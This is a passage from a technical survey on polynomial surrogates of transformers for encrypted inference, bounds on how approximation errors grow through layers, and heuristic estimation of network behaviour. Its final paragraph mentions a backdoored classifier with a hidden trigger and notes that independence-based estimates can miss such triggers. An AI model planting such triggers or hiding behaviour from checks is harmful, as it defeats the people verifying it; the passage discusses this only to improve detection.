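(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

For κ = 100, this factor is 0.82. For κ = 10,000, it is 0.98, so the error shrinks about ten times more slowly. The required degree is therefore proportional to √κ. To limit the error to 0.1% of the function's largest value, the degree must be roughly 3√κ, which is 30 for κ = 100 and 300 for κ = 10,000.

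No polynomial can approximate 1/√v with bounded error on an interval that includes zero, because 1/√v grows without limit near zero while a polynomial stays finite. Layer normalization avoids this problem in principle by adding a small constant ε to the variance. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is at most 10, κ is about a million and the polynomial's degree is about 3,000.

An error in the inverse square root scales all entries of the normalized vector by the same factor, so the vector keeps its direction before the gain is applied and the constant vector is added. In BERT-base, if the computed inverse square root is at most 5% too large, the vectors at this point are at most 5% longer than √768. One can therefore still calculate a guaranteed range for the GELU inputs when layer normalization is approximate.

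#### Newton's method and its limits

Many systems compute the inverse square root with Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate y with

y(3 − vy²)/2.

For v = 4, the value of 1/√v is 0.5. Starting from 0.3, Newton's method gives 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998. Goldschmidt's version produces the same estimates in exact arithmetic but also updates an estimate of √v.

The server has no access to the variance, so it must use a fixed starting value or compute one from a fixed formula. With a starting value of 0.3, the estimates grow without limit for any variance above about 56. A lower starting value would allow larger variances but slow convergence for small ones, because each step multiplies a low estimate by at most 1.5.

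*Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* reports variances from 1 to 10⁹ in trained transformers with a simplified form of attention. A starting value that is safe for a variance of 10⁹ is about 32,000 times too small for a variance of 1, so the method needs at least 26 steps. Each step takes at least two multiplications in a row, so the full sequence takes at least 52. MOAI can do only 20 before it has to reset the noise.

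Zhang and colleagues found a more basic problem in NEXUS, the earlier system whose GELU approximation they also criticized. To avoid some divisions, NEXUS multiplies each entry's deviation from the mean by the number of entries, then sums the squares. The input to the inverse square root is therefore the variance times the cube of the number of entries. BERT-base has 768 entries, so the variance is multiplied by about 453 million, which puts the input far outside the range that NEXUS supports. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NEXUS cannot compute BERT-base's layer normalization.

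This mistake is easy to correct by dividing all inputs by a constant, which leaves κ unchanged and so doesn't make the approximation harder. MOAI first divides the sum by the square or cube of the number of entries, depending on where in the model the normalization occurs.

In practice, approximating layer normalization can reduce accuracy more than approximating softmax. *THE-X* (2022), an early system for encrypted transformers, lost 1.48% on average on a set of language-understanding tasks. Approximating layer normalization caused a 1.08% loss, while approximating softmax with a small trained network caused only 0.09%.

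### Approximating a fixed model

One response to these difficulties is to keep the model's weights and make the polynomials accurate enough. Lee and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for softmax on inputs from −128 to 128. They start with a polynomial within ε of softmax when all inputs lie between −8 and 8. To cover the larger range, they subtract an approximate maximum from the inputs and then squeeze the results into the smaller range. The error is at most β + ε everywhere in the larger range, where β is a constant that accounts for the subtraction and squeezing.

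Subtracting the maximum has to come before squeezing the inputs into the smaller range. Squeezing the inputs 8, 10 and 13 first would turn all three into 8, and softmax would give each a probability of 1/3 instead of the correct 0.006, 0.047 and 0.946. Subtracting the maximum first gives −5, −3 and 0, which already lie in the smaller range.

Lee and colleagues also tested 300 million random inputs, because computing the exact maximum error was intractable. The largest error they found was between 0.004 and 0.022, depending on the number of classes. They needed the wide domain because softmax inputs grew from 0.38 to over 100 while they trained a digit classifier. Encrypted training lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on five datasets.

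Their method works better for a softmax over a few classes than for one over many attention keys. Squeezing raises a very low score to about −8, where the exponential is 0.0003. This hardly matters with ten classes, but 1,000 such keys would together get about a quarter of the attention. Under Gupta and colleagues' cutoff, the smaller range would have to extend to about −12.

THOR and MOAI approximate softmax and layer normalization in existing language models without retraining them. MOAI also works for Llama-3-8B. On three language-understanding tasks, encryption lowered this model's scores from 94.9 to 94.5, from 94.2 to 93.6, and from 84.2 to 82.2. The much smaller BERT-base lost at most 0.2 points on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove no worst-case bound for either model as a whole.

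### Retraining the model

The other response is to change the model until low-degree polynomials are accurate enough. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* presents the first fully polynomial transformer, with about 100 million parameters. Its designers first replaced softmax with a function that acts on each score separately, divided by a factor that depends only on the length of the text. They trained this model from scratch, then continued training with a penalty on the largest variance in each layer and on the largest inputs to the activation functions. They replaced the remaining functions with polynomials only after this training.

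Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2026), in *PowerSoftmax*, scaled this approach up to 32 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, with results comparable to ordinary transformers of the same size. They replaced each exponential in softmax with an even power of the score:

xⱼᵖ / (x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ).

The powers are already polynomials, so only the division needs an approximation. Unlike the denominator in softmax, this one can be zero, so they add a constant such as 0.001 to it before training. They also divide by the average of the powers instead of the sum, because the average doesn't grow with the length of the text. They correct for the length separately, which they can do because it isn't secret.

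The power function does not approximate softmax. For scores of −3, 1 and 2, softmax gives weights of 0.005, 0.27 and 0.73. With p = 4, the power function gives 0.83, 0.01 and 0.16, so most of the attention goes to the lowest score. A model can adapt to this if it is trained from scratch or fine-tuned with the power function, but swapping the functions in a finished model would change its behavior drastically.

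Powerformer, a modified version of BERT-base, removes the divisions by values computed from the input. In place of softmax, it adds a constant to each attention score, raises the result to an odd power and divides by a fixed number. It replaces layer normalization with a linear function. The attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, and they can be negative if the constant is too small. The modified model is then trained to imitate the original.

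Zhang and colleagues applied their own methods for encrypted matrix multiplication to Powerformer's simpler functions, so the two responses can be compared. The table shows how long BERT-base takes to process one input on the same type of graphics card.

| System | Softmax and layer normalization | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| THOR | Approximated | 602 |
| MOAI | Approximated | 284 |
| Powerformer | Replaced, with retraining | 345 |
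| MOAI's methods with Powerformer's functions | Replaced, with retraining | 152 |

With MOAI's methods, the simpler functions save 132 seconds. They need fewer consecutive multiplications, so the noise is reset less often, which accounts for 125 of those seconds.

It is less clear how well such replacements work on harder tasks. *CGF-Softmax*, which proposes a competing method, reports that they lost considerable accuracy on large-scale image classification and more complicated language tasks. It also notes that researchers had tested recent replacements mainly on small models such as BERT and on tasks with two or three possible answers.

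A much simpler function can be enough when the scores stay in a narrow range. In *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) wanted to speed up attention on long texts rather than encrypt it. They replaced eˣ with 1 + x + x²/2 in a BERT model that judges whether sentences are grammatical, then fine-tuned the model again. The modified model scored 58.4, compared with 58.8 for the original. The quadratic worked because BERT's scores stayed in a range where it increases with x. As x falls below −1, the quadratic rises again, and at x = −5 it gives 8.5, while eˣ is about 0.007.

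#### What a retrained model says about the original

Let f be the original model, f′ the retrained one before its last functions become polynomials, and g the final polynomial model. For every input x,

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ + ‖f′(x) − g(x)‖.

Degree theorems and minimax errors help bound only the last term. Small variances and scores make that term easier to bound, but the penalties that produce them also change the weights, which can increase the first term. Researchers measure the effect of retraining by comparing test scores, but two models with nearly equal test scores can give different answers on many inputs.

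A polynomial g found this way can therefore be a good surrogate for the retrained model f′ but not for the original model f. If someone finds a circuit in g, a small bound on the last term supports the claim that f′ behaves like g, but any claim about f needs a separate bound on the change caused by retraining. If a model is trained from scratch in the new form, there is no original model for g to describe. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the retrained model anyway, because the weights they need to explain are those of f′.

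## How layer errors accumulate through a deep transformer

The polynomial approximations of GELU, softmax and layer normalization each have an error bound for one step of one layer. A transformer applies dozens of these steps in sequence, and each later layer can shrink or magnify the errors from earlier ones. A bound for the whole surrogate has to account for the error introduced at each step and how much later layers can magnify it.

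### From one layer to the next

Let xᵢ be the network's activations after layer i and yᵢ the surrogate's. The network computes xᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁), and the surrogate computes yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). Adding and subtracting Fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) splits their difference into two parts:

xᵢ − yᵢ = [Fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁) − Fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)] + [Fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) − Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)].

The first bracket compares the original layer's outputs on two different inputs, so its length is at most the layer's Lipschitz constant Kᵢ times the incoming error. The second compares the original and simplified layers on the same input. Its length is at most the local error δᵢ, which is what the bounds for single layers limit. If eᵢ is the length of xᵢ − yᵢ, then

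eᵢ ≤ Kᵢ · eᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ.

Both models start from the same input, so e₀ = 0. Applying the rule n times gives

eₙ ≤ δₙ + Kₙδₙ₋₁ + KₙKₙ₋₁δₙ₋₂ + … + Kₙ…K₂δ₁.

Each local error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers. The table shows the total error for 12 layers, each with a local error of 0.01.

| Lipschitz constant of every layer | Bound on the final error | Share from the first layer |
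|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 2 | 41 | 50% |

With a constant of 2, the first layer's error counts 2,048 times as much as the last layer's. To bring the total back down to 0.12 with all layers contributing equally, the first layer's local error would have to be about 0.000005. A surrogate whose accuracy can vary by layer should therefore usually be most accurate in the early layers.

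### The surrogate's own activations

The local error bound δᵢ has to hold at yᵢ₋₁, the surrogate's activations, which may lie outside the range of the original network's. On the interval from −4 to 4, the best quadratic approximation to a ReLU has a maximum error of 0.25. Suppose the original network's pre-activations stay in that interval, but errors from earlier layers shift the surrogate's by up to 1. The surrogate's pre-activation can then be 5, where the quadratic is off by 0.875.

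A valid bound requires working from the first layer to the last and widening each layer's interval by the error that can reach it. In a chain of 12 single neurons with weights of 1, let eᵢ₋₁ be the error bound after layer i − 1. The quadratic for layer i must cover the interval from −(4 + eᵢ₋₁) to 4 + eᵢ₋₁, so its local error is (4 + eᵢ₋₁)/16. The final bound is about 4.3. Ignoring the widening would give 12 · 0.25 = 3, which is not a valid bound.

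One can also decompose the difference the other way and measure the local error at the network's activations. The factor Kᵢ is then the Lipschitz constant of the simplified layer, and the domain problem returns because this constant depends on the range of inputs. For example, the quadratic for −4 to 4 has a slope of 1.5 at 4, where the ReLU's slope is 1, and it gets steeper beyond 4.

### Residual connections

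Each attention or feedforward layer B in a transformer adds its output to its input, giving x + B(x). According to *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), the Lipschitz constant of this sum is at most 1 plus that of B. Even if every B has a constant of only 1, the bound doubles at each residual connection, so the 24 connections in a 12-layer transformer give a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

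The error grows by the full factor of 2 when B's output changes in the same direction as the incoming error, as when B(x) = x. If the change in B's output is as long as the incoming error but perpendicular to it, the error grows by only √2 per connection, or by 4,096 over 24 connections. If the change is equally long and opposite, the two cancel. A bound based only on the Lipschitz constant of B has to use the factor of 2.

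Newhouse and colleagues avoid the doubling by changing the architecture. With N residual connections, they compute a weighted average,

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · B(x),

which has a constant of at most 1 if B does. If B has a constant of 10 and N is 24, each connection has a constant of up to 1.375, and all 24 together allow a factor of about 2,100.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization limits the length of its output, so a surrogate that computes this step exactly always passes vectors from a known domain to the next attention or feedforward layer. The error in those vectors is also limited, because two points on a sphere are never further apart than its diameter, which is about 55 for 768 entries and gains of 1.

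But normalization can magnify a small error before it reaches this limit. For example, if a vector has entries 0.001 and −0.001 and the stabilizing constant ε is 0.00001, the normalized entries are about 0.30 and −0.30. Swapping the two original entries moves the input by 0.0028 and the output by 0.85, about 300 times as far.

However, if the standard deviation of the entries is at least s in both the network and the surrogate, normalization multiplies the error by at most 1/s times the largest gain. With s = 10 and gains of 1, it reduces the error to a tenth or less. A worst-case bound can use this smaller factor only with a proof that no input produces a standard deviation below s in either network. Without that proof, the factor is finite only because of ε. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official code for *LipsFormer*, a vision transformer designed to be Lipschitz continuous, sets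 a constant similar to ε to zero in its attention layers, which may make a finite bound impossible.

### Attention

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. To see why, suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, R and −R, and all weight matrices are 1. For the first token, every score is 0, so each token gets a third of the attention and the output is 0.

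Moving the first token slightly, from 0 to h, raises its score for the second token by Rh and lowers its score for the third by Rh. Attention shifts from the third token, at −R, toward the second, at R, and the output changes by about (2R² + 1)/3 times h. This factor is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. It grows with the square of R because larger inputs increase both the shift in attention and the distance between the values.

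The constant is finite on a bounded domain. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because a model has finitely many possible inputs. The bounds can still be very large because they grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

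Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that one attention head on T tokens, each with a vector of length at most R, has a Lipschitz constant of at most

‖V‖ · √T · (1 + 2R²‖A‖).

Here V is the matrix that produces the values, and A is the product of the query and key matrices after the usual scaling. The distance between two inputs is measured over all tokens together. For 196 tokens with normalized vectors of 1,024 entries, R is 32. If ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are both 1, the bound is about 29,000. In the same case, a 2024 bound by Castin, Ablin and Peyré is about 50,000, and the bound in *Specformer* (2024) is more than 15 billion.

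A constant of 29,000 is still far too large for the depth recursion. With one such head per layer, 12 layers would multiply an error by up to 10⁵³, even without feedforward layers or residual connections.

The choice of distance matters too. Newhouse and colleagues measure the error in a sequence by its largest error at any single token, and the size of a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. They also divide the attention scores by the head's dimension instead of its square root. Their bound for the attention step is then

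max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest RMS sizes of the queries, keys and values. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It is 1 when all three sizes are at most 1, and 100 when they are 10.

### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz limit

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a transformer with a small Lipschitz constant can predict text well. They removed layer normalization, used the averaged residual connections and the rescaled attention, and limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix (adjusted for its shape) throughout training. Each model in the table has about 145 million parameters and was trained on internet text.

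| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. The last model needed four times as much training text as the others. Training the modified architecture failed when the weights had no limit.

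Newhouse and colleagues calculate the bound in two passes. The first pass limits the size of the activations at every layer, because the attention bound depends on it. The second applies the depth recursion without the local errors. With a weight limit of 16, a feedforward block can multiply the size of a vector by up to 16 · 16/1.1289, or about 227 (the divisor comes from their rescaled GELU). Averaging the block's output with its input reduces this factor to about 10, so twelve such blocks allow activations of about 10¹² before counting attention. The attention bound grows with the square of the activation limit, and the second pass multiplies the attention bounds of all layers together.

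The largest activation observed in the sample text was 160, far below the worst case that the first pass allows for. Other text could produce larger activations, and the network's true Lipschitz constant is unknown, but the gap suggests that much of the 10²⁶⁴ comes from the calculation rather than the network.

Small bounds are easier to achieve in shallow networks. A three-block transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare with 60% accuracy. An image classifier with a bound of 15.2 was harder to fool than an ordinarily trained one with a bound of 7,619, and both were 45% accurate.

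Theorists have since looked for architectures that avoid this compromise. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* replaces each block with a small gradient descent step on some function. For the function x²/2 and a step size of 0.1, the block computes x − 0.1x = 0.9x, so the residual connection shrinks errors instead of doubling them. The paper proves that such transformers can approximate any function in a class with limited Lipschitz constants. The theorem doesn't establish how accurately a trained model of this kind would predict text.

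### Why products of norms are too large

Multiplying norms assumes the worst direction at every layer, as it did in the pruned network with three hidden neurons. This can greatly overestimate the total magnification. For example, in a stack of 12 wide linear layers with independent random weights, scaled so that each layer preserves the length of a vector on average, each layer has a spectral norm close to 2, so the product of the norms is about 4,096. But random matrix theory gives a spectral norm of only about 5.8 for the product of the 12 matrices, because the directions that the layers magnify most rarely line up.

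For these layers, one can add up local errors of 0.01 in three ways.

| Method | Total error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the norms of the later layers | 41 |
| Multiply the later layers together, then take the norm | 0.46 |
| Assume unrelated error directions | 0.035 |

The first two figures are valid worst-case bounds. The last, √12 · 0.01, is the typical length of a sum of 12 unrelated errors that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink on average.

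Measurements on trained networks also suggested that typical errors grow much less than the norms allow. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one layer of an image classifier and found that the noise shrank, relative to the signal, as it passed through the later layers. They used this noise stability to explain why networks can be compressed. But compression errors are not random noise, and a network that is stable to random noise may still rapidly amplify an error in some direction.

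#### Semidefinite bounds

In a network with ReLUs, one cannot just multiply the layers together because different neurons are active on different inputs. Semidefinite methods, such as the one Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, use the fact that when any input to a ReLU changes, the output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. These methods write this as an inequality for each neuron and search for the smallest Lipschitz bound that follows from the weights and all the inequalities.

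The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The semidefinite method finds the exact value of 1 because the two neurons move the output in opposite directions as x changes.

The method can't use the fact that the two neurons are never active together. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, it allows both slopes to be 1 at once and gives a bound of 2, although the true constant is again 1. The calculation also uses a matrix with a row for every neuron, so the computation required grows quickly with network size. Newhouse and colleagues mention the method as a way to tighten their own bound but leave this to future work.

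#### Local bounds

A bound can also be smaller if it covers only the neighborhood of one input. Yudin and colleagues give a second bound for attention, which uses the actual attention weights at that input:

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m).

P is the matrix of attention weights, X contains the tokens' vectors, and m is the largest sensitivity of softmax for any query. If a query's two largest attention weights are p₁ and p₂, its sensitivity is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 0.5 when two tokens share all the attention equally, but only 0.02 when one token gets 99% and another gets 1%. It is also small when attention is spread evenly over many tokens.

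In a large vision transformer, this bound on softmax's sensitivity was on average 3.5% too high, compared with 85% for the best earlier bound. Averaged over 5,000 images, the resulting attention bound was smaller than the earlier bounds in every head and layer. Penalizing softmax sensitivity during training also considerably reduced the whole model's sensitivity at the test images.

For a surrogate, the bound must hold everywhere between the network's activations and the surrogate's, so we need to know how far apart these activations are before we can use it. Over all possible inputs, the second bound is worse than the first. Some input may split a query's attention equally between two tokens, making m = 0.5, and ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the number of tokens rather than to its square root. With the earlier values of 196 tokens and R = 32, the second bound could reach about 200,000.

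### Estimates that presume independence

For the random layers, the typical error of 0.035 was less than a tenth of the tightest worst-case bound. Gross and colleagues found a similar gap in their max-finding transformer and suggested estimating typical errors. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), such estimates are based on the presumption of independence that Christiano, Neyman and Xu described.

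For errors in a deep network, this presumption replaces the sum of lengths with a sum of squares. If layer i multiplies the length of a typical error by aᵢ, the expected squared error is

vᵢ = aᵢ² · vᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ².

For 12 layers with aᵢ = 1.1 and local errors of 0.01, the root-mean-square total is about 0.065, compared with the worst-case 0.21. If two layers' errors turn out to be correlated, one can add a term for that correlation and still treat the other errors as uncorrelated.

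The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to turn such reasoning into a practical tool. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it set the goal of estimating a network's behavior from its weights more accurately than by running the network on random inputs. It hopes to find rare but dangerous behavior that no test input triggers.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this goal for wide networks with random weights. Their method describes the activations at each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how groups of neurons depend on one another beyond what smaller groups explain. An exact formula gives the cumulants after a matrix multiplication. For activation functions, the method uses a truncated Hermite expansion. It tracks cumulants only up to some order K, which amounts to assuming that larger groups of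 neurons have no dependence beyond what smaller groups explain.

This assumption fails for a neuron paired with itself. Two different neurons in a wide random network are almost uncorrelated, but a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 however wide the network is. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues handle these cases separately. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

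#### What the estimates had achieved by 2026

For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (depth/width)ᴷ. If K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers could increase the error by a factor of 512.

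In a test on rare events, the network's last step checked whether a value exceeded a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Drawing that many samples is worse than guessing zero for events this rare, because the samples will almost never include one.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used the weights of a random network and a smaller one to estimate the average difference between their outputs. They trained the smaller network to reduce this estimate, without running either network on any input. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The same kind of calculation could estimate a surrogate's average error.

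Greater depth remains a problem. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates. The first phase used random 32-layer networks, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods there tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

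*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries, reports that the third-order method's error grew roughly with depth to the power 2.7 and the fourth-order method's with depth to the power 4.1, although jamesrahenry compiled the survey with the help of a language model. Both exponents are close to the conjectured values. One team reduced the third-order method's error at layer 32 by 77%, but it was still about eight times that of a carefully designed sampling method.

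#### Trained networks

Training creates dependencies that the method doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network. The researchers hope to record which ones matter and update that record with each training step, but they have not yet made this work. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, they write that even matching sampling on a model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

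Even where the estimates are accurate, they guarantee less than a worst-case bound does. The theorem of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues bounds the squared error averaged over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network may be far off. The estimated quantity is also an average over Gaussian inputs, not a worst case.

Someone who chooses the weights is also best placed to exploit the presumption of independence. The hidden trigger that made a classifier output "9" whenever a black diamond appeared is a deliberate dependence between certain pixels and one output. An estimate that presumes independence can miss such a trigger, but a worst-case bound over all images has to allow for it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list networks with adversarially chosen weights as an open problem, and expect a solution to need information about how the weights were chosen.
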